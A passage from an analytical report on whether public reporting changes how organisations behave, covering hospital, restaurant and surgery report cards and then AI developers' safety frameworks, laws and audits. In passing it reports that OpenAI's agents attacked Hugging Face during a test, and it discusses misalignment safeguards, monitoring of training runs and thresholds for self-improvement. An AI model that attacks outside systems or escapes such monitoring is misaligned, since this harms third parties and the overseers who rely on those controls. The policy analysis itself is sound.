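| | Public report | Private report | No report |
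|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement activities in obstetrics, out of 7 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Improvement activities in cardiac care, out of 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Share of hospitals with poor obstetric ratings that were working to reduce haemorrhage after birth | 88% | 27% | 9% |

The hospitals described their own activities, and those in the public report had the most reason to exaggerate. The 2005 follow-up is more convincing because it used state data on patients. Of the eight hospitals that the public report had rated worse than expected in obstetrics, only one still had that rating two years later. In the private group, about two thirds of the poorly rated hospitals had not improved their rating, and the share was almost as high in the group with no report. Some hospitals would have recovered from an unlucky year anyway, but that should have happened in all three groups.

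The result still has weaknesses. The 24 hospitals were not chosen at random, and the Alliance's earlier work may have made them more responsive. When Hibbard and colleagues compared average improvement and adjusted for hospital size, the public group did no better than the private one, mainly because one large hospital's rating fell. Without that hospital the public group improved the most, but this makes the finding fragile. Some of the improvement may also have come from record-keeping rather than better care. When asked how their scores would rise, 15% of respondents at the publicly rated hospitals mentioned only changes in how they coded their records.

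Patients did not move to better hospitals. Most doctors in the area worked with only one hospital, so changing hospital usually meant changing doctor. But people who had come across the report remembered it. Before publication, 40% of those surveyed could name a lower-rated hospital. Among people exposed to the report, 63% could do so shortly afterwards and 46% two years later. Managers had correctly expected the report to affect their hospitals' public image but not their market share. Reputation therefore seems the most likely explanation for the improvement.

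### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county's board voted unanimously to make restaurants display their hygiene grades. From January 1998 inspectors gave each restaurant a card for its window after an inspection: an A for a score of 90 to 100, a B for 80 to 89, a C for 70 to 79, or the score itself if it was below 70. Cities within the county could decide whether display was compulsory, but restaurants received a card either way.

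In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) combined inspection scores with tax data on the revenue of 13,544 restaurants. After they adjusted for changes in the scoring rules, scores rose by 4.4 points where display of hygiene grade cards was compulsory and by 3.25 points where it was voluntary. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to its hygiene score. Unlike patients in Wisconsin, customers in Los Angeles could easily eat somewhere else. With compulsory display, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by about 1% at those with a C.

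Higher scores could mean cleaner kitchens or more lenient inspectors. To rule out leniency, Jin and Leslie relied on a third finding, that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, showed that this finding is unreliable. A large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the cards arrived, and illness then fell across the region. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent effect.

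In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) confirmed that the fall was pronounced compared with central and northern California but insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the policy might have affected areas outside the county. The critics' response, *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, adds two earlier years of data and finds no evidence of an effect on admissions.

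The critics' argument is stronger. They did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, but without the finding that illness fell, it is much harder to tell whether kitchens became cleaner. Inspectors seem to respond to publicity, since scores dropped right after the television series. According to the Transparency Policy Project, Ho's other research found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York.

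### Heart surgery in New York and Pennsylvania

New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for coronary bypass surgery in December 1990, and Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how sick the patients were, but surgeons can see signs of risk that a database does not record. A surgeon who turns away the riskiest patients can therefore improve a published rate without operating any better. The example below uses invented numbers and ignores the adjustment.

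| | Surgeon accepts everyone | Surgeon turns away 15 sicker patients |
|---|---|---|
| Healthier patients operated on (2% die) | 80 | 80 |
| Sicker patients operated on (10% die) | 20 | 5 |
| Expected deaths after surgery | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| Published death rate | 3.6% | 2.5% |
| Expected deaths among those turned away (20% die) | 0 | 3.0 |
| Total expected deaths | 3.6 | 5.1 |

The published rate falls by almost a third while total deaths rise by more than 40%.

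*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) looked for this pattern in Medicare records from 1987 to 1994, using difference-in-differences to compare the two states with the rest of the country. It measured how ill patients were by their hospital use in the year before treatment. By this measure, bypass patients in the two states became 3.7% to 5.3% less ill relative to those elsewhere. Heart attack patients as a whole did not. They are a useful comparison because hospitals have little chance to choose their patients in an emergency.

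The reports looked successful among bypass patients alone, whose deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point, but deaths did not fall among all heart attack patients. Heart attack patients who had been in hospital during the previous year became about two percentage points more likely to return with heart failure. The one clear benefit was that more of the sickest heart attack patients went to teaching hospitals. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the reports did more harm than good, at least in the short run. They added that surgeons and hospitals may improve their skills over a longer period, which their data could not show.

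### Why the results differ

Providers probably respond to a report in whatever way is easiest for them. Unlike a surgeon, who can decline a risky patient, a maternity ward can hardly turn away a woman in labour, so the Wisconsin hospitals had more reason to work on preventing haemorrhage. Restaurants could get better results by cleaning their kitchens or by having a lenient inspector.

Studies also differ in what they count as success. According to The Hospitalist, nearly a dozen studies have examined whether public reporting leads to more efforts to improve, and they fairly consistently find that it does. Evidence on the results of those efforts is more mixed. Ho and colleagues cite research finding that nursing home report cards led patients towards better homes, but only minimally.

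None of the three main cases closely resembles a report on a voluntary standard. The surgery reports were mandatory, and the Wisconsin hospitals had no say in whether they were rated. Most Los Angeles restaurants eventually had to display their grades, and inspectors could close any restaurant with very poor hygiene. A closer comparison is the Wisconsin Collaborative for Healthcare Quality, a group of medical practices that chose to publish their results. The Commonwealth Fund (2013) reports that these practices improved in many areas, including cholesterol control and breast cancer screening, but could act on only some of the published measures. Practices that volunteer to publish their results are probably keener to improve than those that don't, so this case is weak evidence of how reluctant companies would respond.

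### Choices in writing a report

Anyone who publishes results about named companies, including the outside groups that score AI developers, has to make several decisions that affect how the companies respond.

Hibbard and colleagues argue that readers must be able to see at once which organizations perform best and worst. A full ranking shows this but often exaggerates small differences. A pass mark is easy to understand, but it gives companies far above or below it little reason to improve. It also becomes less useful as more companies pass. By the end of 1998, for example, about 70% of Los Angeles restaurants scored above 90. Three bands, like those in the Wisconsin report, are a reasonable compromise.

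An industry average can show whether a problem is getting worse, but it doesn't put any manager's reputation at stake. A regulator that wants companies to change should publish both the average and the results for named companies.

**Companies that do not respond.** Customers can treat a company's silence as a bad sign only if they notice it. In theory, if every restaurant with an A displays it, customers who notice will assume that the others have a B or worse, so the best of those will display their grades too, and so on down the scale. In Los Angeles, an A raised revenue by 3.3% when display was voluntary, compared with 5.7% when it was mandatory, and Jin and Leslie suspect that many customers did not know display was optional. A regulator should therefore list every company it approached, mark those that refused to answer, and rate them on outside evidence where it has any.

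**Right of reply.** The publicly rated hospitals in Wisconsin were the most critical of the report's validity, and the worst performers among them were the most critical. But some objections to a report will still be correct. Hibbard and colleagues suggest keeping the first round private and making the methods clearer. Companies should have a fixed period to correct facts and the right to publish a response, but no veto.

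**Confidential evidence.** Some evidence would help offenders if it became public, as the Australian court recognised about X's answers on abuse material. The regulator can still publish its conclusions, describe the kind of evidence behind them and state which ones readers cannot check.

**How often to publish.** Hibbard and colleagues think hospitals need to know that another report will follow within a year or two. Otherwise a company can wait for the bad publicity to pass. But reports that come too often may mostly reflect chance. Ho and colleagues cite a study in which the grades given to schools affected house prices at first, but the effect faded because the grades fluctuated so much. Los Angeles let restaurants pay $161 for an extra inspection, at most once a year, so that an owner who fixed a problem did not have to keep a bad grade for months.

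### Would naming work for Ofcom?

In the BBC's *Ofcom vows to name and shame platforms over online sexism*, Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, said transparency would be "a very strong incentive". The Wisconsin evidence gives her some support. The hospitals improved without losing patients, so naming platforms could work even though many women can't easily leave one where their friends or customers are. Naming also suits measures that are hard to turn into a single rule for dating apps, games and search engines.

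The comparison has limits because the Wisconsin hospitals were non-profits that depended on local goodwill and donations. A global platform may care much less about its reputation in one country, and a site that attracts users because it tolerates abuse might even welcome a bad rating. Nicky Morgan, a former secretary of state, told the BBC that some platforms "just won't care".

Women's organisations make a similar objection. The End Violence Against Women Coalition wants the guidance to become a mandatory code like those for terrorism and child sexual abuse, and argues that platforms won't fix the problem until someone makes them. It also says many women will suffer preventable harm before Ofcom reports in 2027. SWGfL's *Progress from Ofcom, but Stronger Measures Still Needed to Protect Women* welcomes the plan to name platforms but says guidance cannot replace enforceable duties. In November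 2025 the charity, which runs StopNCII.org, urged Parliament to create an official register of hashes and require platforms to take down intimate images within 48 hours.

These objections are strongest where the right action is clear and delay does serious damage, as with intimate images. A company should not be able to accept bad publicity and leave such images up. But a binding rule doesn't guarantee compliance. By November 2025 Ofcom had issued only two fines under the Act, and 4chan had refused to pay its £20,000 penalty. Public reporting seems a sensible way to start for measures such as prompts that ask users to reconsider a message, where nobody yet knows what works best.

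Ofcom also has to avoid repeating the mistake of the surgery reports. If it rated platforms on how well they handled complaints, they could improve their scores by making it harder to complain. A survey that includes women who have left a platform would be harder to manipulate.

### The threat of legislation

Companies that don't fear bad publicity may still fear a new law, which Ofcom may recommend if their action "falls short", according to SCL. Whether this adds any pressure depends on how much a company can reduce the chance of a law by cooperating. In simplified form, a company gains from adopting a measure voluntarily if

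cost of the measure < benefit to its reputation + (p₁ − p₂) × cost of the law

Here, p₁ is the probability of a law if the company does not cooperate and p₂ is the probability if it does. Suppose the measure costs £10 million, the benefit to the company's reputation is worth £4 million and a law would cost it £30 million. If cooperation reduces the probability of a law from 40% to 10%, the right-hand side is £13 million and the company should adopt the measure. If the probability is 40% either way, the right-hand side is only £4 million, which is less than the measure costs, though the company might still act early to prepare for the law.

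Each company may also prefer to let the others do the work. Parliament will probably judge the industry as a whole, so one company among 20 might reduce the probability by only 1.5 percentage points, which is worth £450,000 in this example. Ofcom could reduce this free-rider problem by recommending powers that apply only to companies that fell short.

Evidence from Los Angeles suggests that the prospect of a law matters. Scores rose almost as much in cities with voluntary display as in those with compulsory display, and Jin and Leslie think restaurants may have been preparing for a mandate. They caution that they cannot separate this from the effect of the cards themselves with their data.

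"Falls short" is too vague to be much of a threat, because companies can't tell what would trigger a recommendation and Ofcom can always decide later that progress was sufficient. Before it collects the evidence, Ofcom should publish:

- the measures that matter most and the level of uptake it expects from each large provider
- the date on which it will decide, and the evidence it will use
- the legal change it will recommend if providers miss that level
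- what it will leave voluntary if they reach it, unless serious new harms emerge.

The last commitment matters because a company has little reason to cooperate if it expects the same law whatever it does. Ofcom can't promise that Parliament will act, so ministers would also need to commit to answer Ofcom's recommendation by a fixed date. The threat is more credible for measures that Ofcom can add to its Codes under existing law, as it did with hash matching.

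## What AI safety frameworks promise and which laws apply

Legislators have turned some of AI developers' voluntary promises into law. A large developer now breaks California law if it fails to follow its own published framework. But the developer still writes that framework, so the law's effect depends heavily on what the framework contains.

### How the frameworks began

Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, dates the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published a draft of its Preparedness Framework that December. The version history in Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* begins on 17 May 2024.

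Four days later, at an international summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The three best-known safety frameworks already existed in some form, although people often trace such frameworks to this agreement. The agreement committed many more companies to the practice. Each signatory agreed to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each also agreed to decide what level of severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it would keep the risks from its models below that level, and not develop or deploy a model if it could not.

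The signatories set their own thresholds, and nobody can penalise a company that breaks the agreement. The agreement still had some effect on the adoption of safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the independent AI safety research organisation METR, lists twelve developers with published policies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia.

### Six kinds of promise

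The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use different terms but cover mostly the same topics: tests before release, capability thresholds, safeguards, security, internal governance and publication.

Testing is the most concrete of these. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) commits the company to assessing the dangerous capabilities of each new frontier model (one of its most advanced) before first releasing it outside the company. But a small release to trusted testers can go ahead without the assessment if an internal body accepts the remaining risk. A later version of the same model needs a new assessment only if Google DeepMind believes its capabilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier conclusion.

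Anthropic has moved away from a fixed testing schedule. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some internal ones. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than any it has already analysed.

A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous capability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) tracks three areas of capability, one of which is biology and chemistry, and has thresholds called High and Critical. Google DeepMind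 has "critical" levels and, since April 2026, lower "tracked" levels for significant but less severe harm.

Some thresholds are very hard to define. Anthropic considers its threshold for automated AI research met if, among other conditions, AI capabilities improve at double the earlier rate. Because this progress compounds, doubling the rate means squaring the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain (3 × 3). At double the rate, the yearly gain would be 81-fold (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily be enough, because it might not double the rate of progress.

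Safeguards limit the harm that people can do with a model or that the model can do by itself. For example, Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers for help with weapons. Google DeepMind must write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before it releases a model that has reached a critical level.

Whether a company's safeguards are acceptable can depend on its competitors. Google DeepMind may consider whether another company's public model is just as capable and less well protected. OpenAI can similarly adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that overall risk does not increase, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. This is somewhat reasonable, because a strict safeguard prevents little harm if criminals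 can use a rival's model instead. But an auditor then can't judge one company's safeguards without knowing a good deal about its competitors.

Security measures protect a model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. Google DeepMind rates these measures on a scale from RAND, an American research institute. The company recommends a little more than level 2 for models that greatly assist cyberattacks, level 3 for models that have substantially accelerated AI development, and level 4 for models that could fully replace its own AI research teams. It adds that the whole industry would have to adopt level 4.

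The frameworks differ most on internal governance. Anthropic has an officer responsible for carrying out the policy, a channel for staff to report violations anonymously, and quarterly updates to the board about those reports. It also promises to commission an outside review of its compliance roughly once a year. Google DeepMind has one paragraph on governance, which mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews but names no officer or committee. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk considers the latest version an improvement overall but calls its coverage of governance thin, which seems fair.

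OpenAI planned to publish separate reports on capabilities and safeguards with each new model, according to The Decoder. Anthropic maintains a public list of safety targets called the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it describes as goals rather than "hard commitments". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic says falling short of them would "reflect poorly" on it.

Anthropic also grades its own progress. By 1 January 2027, it aimed to be at least as good at finding ways around its safeguards as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as completed on 6 October 2026, after the company compared its automated system with the results of its bounties. The claim may well be right, but Anthropic set the goal, designed the comparison and announced the result.

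### Which promises an outsider could check

The table sorts eight clauses by the evidence that would show compliance. The two OpenAI entries are based on reports in The Decoder and in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026).

| Developer and kind of promise | Promise | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, publication | Publish a Risk Report every three to six months | Public documents. Anyone can compare the dates. |
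| OpenAI, publication | Publish reports on capabilities and safeguards with each new model | Public documents, although these can't show whether the reports are complete. |
| Anthropic, safeguards | Keep classifiers "at least as robust as" the first ones it used for this purpose | Outside tests, if the testers can attack the original version as well. |
| Google DeepMind, tests | Assess a new frontier model before its first external release | Internal records that give the dates of the tests and any exceptions. |
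| Anthropic, governance | Share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees | Internal records. |
| OpenAI, safeguards | Protect against misaligned behaviour when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy | Internal records, once the auditor and OpenAI agree on what the clause means. |
| Anthropic, thresholds | Consider the AI research threshold met "if we determine" that one of two conditions holds | None. Outsiders can dispute the judgement, but the clause depends on what Anthropic determines. |
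| Google DeepMind, security | Apply the recommended security level, "or we otherwise assess" that security is adequate | None. The company's own opinion is enough to satisfy the clause. |

If a Google DeepMind model reaches a threshold with a recommended security level of 3, the company can protect it at level 2 and still keep its promise, as long as it considers level 2 adequate. The framework gives examples of acceptable reasons, such as matching the security that other companies apply to similar models, but doesn't limit the company to them. An auditor could ask to see the assessment but could hardly find a breach. The company could make compliance easier to check, while keeping its discretion, by promising that a named executive will record the reasons for any exception before the model's release. Internal records would then show whether the executive had done so.

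The OpenAI clause on autonomy has already caused a dispute. In February 2026, Fortune reports, safety experts claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach High for cybersecurity, without required safeguards against misalignment (behaviour its developers did not intend). OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also operate independently for long periods, which it said this one had not demonstrated. An auditor can't settle this with more test results, because the two sides disagree about what OpenAI promised. OpenAI could have avoided much of the argument by stating in advance which test of autonomy would count.

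The clauses that are easiest to check are often not the ones that matter most. An auditor can count how many employees received a report but learns little from that count about whether the report was right. Anthropic's yearly outside review has the same weakness, since under the company's policy it will cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Anthropic could hold every meeting, publish every report on time and pass the review, yet still badly misjudge a model. Members of Responsible Care could similarly adopt the required management practices without cutting their emissions. Anthropic's policy also does not commit the company to publishing the review's results.

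### When a company rewrites its own standard

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy and disclosed several lapses. In one, it finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. In another, its tests in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy specified. The new version of the policy extended the testing interval to six months and replaced the fixed margin with a requirement for informal estimates.

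Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing these lapses, which outsiders would probably never have discovered. Its explanation that a rushed test could be worse than a slightly late one is also reasonable. But the revision made both promises easier to keep just after Anthropic had missed them. If companies often loosen their promises after missing them, perfect compliance could reflect a weaker standard rather than better conduct.

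The change in February 2026 was much larger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protections. Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) introduced as a voluntary framework, separates the company's plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it can't commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

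Anthropic argues that if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful companies will set the pace and the world may become less safe. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that it leads its competitors, or if it has strong evidence that they are containing the risk and it has not yet matched them. In other situations it may pause but has no duty to. This is difficult to reconcile with the Seoul agreement, in which companies promised, with no exception for competition, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds.

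thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. A personal post by an Anthropic employee, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Both are largely right. Anthropic did not violate the policy by using a power that it had reserved. But a company has the strongest reason to withdraw a promise when keeping it would be most expensive, so outsiders can't rely much on a promise that comes with such a power.

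Later revisions strengthened some commitments and weakened others. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. In July the company committed to disclosing the existence of every redaction in the public reports. The same revision reduced the number of employees who must receive a fully unredacted report from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200.

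### A threshold that moved before the company met it

Anthropic also reworded its threshold for automated AI research twice in 2026. In April it clarified that the doubling in the threshold referred to the rate of AI progress, not researchers' productivity. In July it specified that steady or slowing progress would not meet the threshold, even if AI tools were making progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. Its reason was that the threshold should capture the start of runaway self-improvement, in which each generation of AI speeds up work on the next.

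On 5 November, METR published an assessment of Anthropic's research. METR estimated that benchmark scores for the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The interval includes 2, so this estimate alone can't show whether the rate had doubled. The estimate may also use a different baseline from the policy, which compares progress with a period when AI contributed little to the research.

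METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) the same day. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the redactions affected the findings.

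Five days later, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares this with a document from the day before the filing, in which Anthropic said its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true because they concern different things.

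Anthropic must obtain a full outside review of a Risk Report if the public version is significantly redacted and the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes crosses the threshold itself. Anthropic could therefore meet the threshold as a company without having a model that triggers the review. Before Anthropic's next report, an auditor should ask it to explain how the company-level and model-level provisions fit together.

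*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The policy allows such a pause, but Anthropic could end it at any time without breaking the policy, unless one of the two situations involving competitors applies. The pause may be good evidence that the company takes the risk seriously, but it isn't necessarily evidence of compliance.

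Anthropic may soon revise the policy again. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says the company is considering changes to preserve human control over the development of its most advanced models.

### OpenAI's revision

OpenAI announced changes to its framework after its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July 2026. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company said that the attack and early evidence about Astra, a forthcoming model, had made stronger safeguards more urgent. Astra appeared likely enough to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity that OpenAI had to prepare for that possibility.

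The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. The company had also begun requiring a new form of monitoring for its most capable training runs, which used about 20% more computing power. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused one kind of training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run.

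These measures appear stricter than the previous ones, and it would be wrong to criticise a company for learning from an incident. But even a stricter framework can make past conduct harder to judge. If OpenAI replaced a clause that it had arguably broken in July, readers of the new document might not know about the old promise. A revision can also strengthen monitoring while loosening thresholds, so an auditor needs to compare the versions clause by clause.

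### Which version an auditor should apply

An auditor should judge each decision by the version of the framework in force on the day the company made it. For example, Anthropic completed some tests three days after the three-month deadline that applied in 2024. A later version extended the deadline to six months, so an auditor who used that version would record no lapse.

A single model may also fall under several versions, because a company can start testing under one and release the model under another. An auditor could deal with this as follows:

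1. Collect every version of the framework, the date on which each took effect, and any internal guidance on how staff should interpret it.
2. Match each test, approval and release to the version in force that day.
3. Where a company changed a relevant clause in, say, the 90 days before a decision, report the result under both the old and the new wording.
4. Report any breach of an earlier version, even if the company has since removed the clause.

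The 90-day period is only an example, but the auditor should choose the period before seeing the results. The third step lets readers see when a company passed only because of a late change, without treating every late change as suspicious.

Anthropic makes this work fairly easy. It keeps old versions on its website, usually with the changes marked, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on how the policy changed since the previous report. Google DeepMind lists the dates of its four versions. Neither practice helps with unwritten interpretations, such as what OpenAI's staff understood "in conjunction with" to mean when they approved GPT-5.3-Codex, so companies should write those down at the time.

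### What the law now requires

Three laws in force or about to take effect require large developers to manage severe risks. The table shows their main provisions. An "operation" is a single calculation during training, and lawmakers use the total as a rough measure of how powerful a model is.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with further duties for those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Large developers, defined in much the same way | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
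| Main duties | Publish and follow a framework, publish a report on each new model, and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | Publish and follow a framework, and report safety incidents within 72 hours | Test models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep models secure |
| Who sees the evidence | The public sees frameworks and model reports. California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of risk assessments for internal use. | The public sees frameworks. A new office in the Department of Financial Services oversees developers. | Mainly the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission |
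| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, comes closest to enforcing voluntary promises. A large developer must describe in a framework how it sets thresholds, assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, protects its model weights, uses outside assessors and governs this work internally. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty if the company doesn't follow its framework. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

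The law does not say how strict the framework has to be. A company that promises level 3 security and delivers level 2 risks a penalty, but one that promises only the security it considers adequate probably doesn't. Developers therefore have a reason to replace firm promises with flexible ones. California could counter this with guidance on how specific a framework must be. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, lists the level of detail among the choices that will shape how the law works for years.

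SB 53 also allows a company to weaken its framework, but the company must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. This at least gives auditors a record. A stronger rule would delay any weakening for a few months after publication, so that a company couldn't relax a promise in the same week it wanted to break it. But the rule would need an exception for real emergencies, and companies might overuse it.

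The law does not necessarily cover every safety policy a company publishes. Anthropic states in a footnote to its Responsible Scaling Policy that it deals with SB 53 in a separate compliance framework, so breaking the policy probably does not by itself violate SB 53. A public statement about the policy might violate the law if it misrepresented how Anthropic manages catastrophic risk. Before starting work, an auditor should ask each company which of its documents it treats as legally binding.

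Ziosi and colleagues see the law mainly as a way of producing evidence. It relies on companies to design their own practices and publish the evidence for them, and on public bodies to check their claims. This is a reasonable approach to risks that legislators don't yet understand well, but its success depends on how much evidence officials can get. Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security and public safety. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit, and keep the redacted text for five years.

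### The EU code for general-purpose AI

The EU AI Act imposes duties on developers directly, so a developer can't avoid them by rewriting its framework. Because these duties are broad, the Commission organised the drafting of a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which was published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. A company that signs can rely on the code to show that it meets the Act, while one that doesn't has to show this another way.

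Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Under that chapter, a company must write a framework and send it to the AI Office. It must also send a report on each model before placing the model on the EU market. Normally it must let independent evaluators test the model too, with exceptions such as when it can't find qualified ones. Google DeepMind promises to review its framework at least once a year, or sooner if it has reason to doubt that it is following the framework. The code contains a very similar requirement.

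The EU's AI Office can see detailed evidence and demand more, but the public may get only summaries. In California, the public can read the frameworks and model reports, though much of the underlying evidence stays inside the company. The EU could fine a company with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million, while California could fine it at most $1 million per violation. A company that cares mainly about money would worry far more about the EU, although a public finding in California could still damage its reputation.

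### Laws on independent audits

Illinois goes further than California and New York on verification. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, requires frontier developers to publish, implement and annually update a safety framework. From 2028, it will also require an annual independent audit. According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*, the law also covers the auditor's access, the retention of records and the publication of results. These provisions could matter as much as the audit itself, because an auditor who can see only public documents can do little to check half the clauses in the table of promises, and the public cannot use secret results to compare companies.

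California passed two laws in 2026 that concern AI auditors. SB 813 calls for the state's Government Operations Agency to convene working groups that will set standards and procedures for independent verification organisations. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or carrying out an AI audit. As Transparency Coalition describes them, neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system, which legislators could consider in early 2027.

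The Illinois law creates demand for audits, and the California laws should help ensure that competent firms can do them. This order makes sense if the standards are ready before 2028. Otherwise the first auditors may have to invent their own methods or accept ones that developers suggest. The register alone will not solve the conflict of interest that affected auditors in Gujarat.

### The White House accord

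The federal government has chosen a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's four-point "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the companies promised to have controls that monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to give the responsible staff enough authority to stop models from hacking other systems. They also promised outside evaluation and an independent board committee to review internal reports on the controls.

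President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it a start. The accord's main advantage over the EU code is that Meta signed the accord. Trump still opposes federal legislation, and Congress has tried to override state AI laws, so the state duties may not last.

The accord is also unclear about what the outside firm will do. Duball refers to both independent audits and third-party evaluation with broad requirements, which are different services. An evaluator might test whether a model can help someone attack a power grid, while an auditor would check whether the company ran the tests it had promised, reported the results accurately and applied the right safeguards before release. Even an excellent evaluation of one model might not show whether the company's staff follow the framework.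 For anyone to check the promise, the signatories would need to publish which firm they have hired, what it may examine, which standard it will apply and when it will report.

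## Judging AI developers from public documents

In 2023 the Biden administration secured eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies but, like the White House accord of September 2026, created no way to monitor them. Researchers later scored the companies using material the companies had published, and other groups grade developers' safety frameworks in a similar way. These assessments are inexpensive and anyone can repeat them. However, a single grade can mix up how good a company's promises are, how much it discloses and whether it keeps its word.

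### Scoring the 2023 White House commitments

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made the commitments in July 2023. Eight more joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to red-team their models, share information about risks, protect model weights and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on their models, study risks to society and support work on problems such as climate change.

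*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies. It turned phrases from the commitments into 30 yes/no indicators, two to seven per commitment. For example, the promise to protect model weights became three indicators: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to the staff who need it.

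The researchers used only material that the companies had released by the end of 2024, such as technical reports, blog posts and the terms of bug bounties. They excluded leaks, news reports and outside analysis. Two of them independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. A company received 1 if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise.

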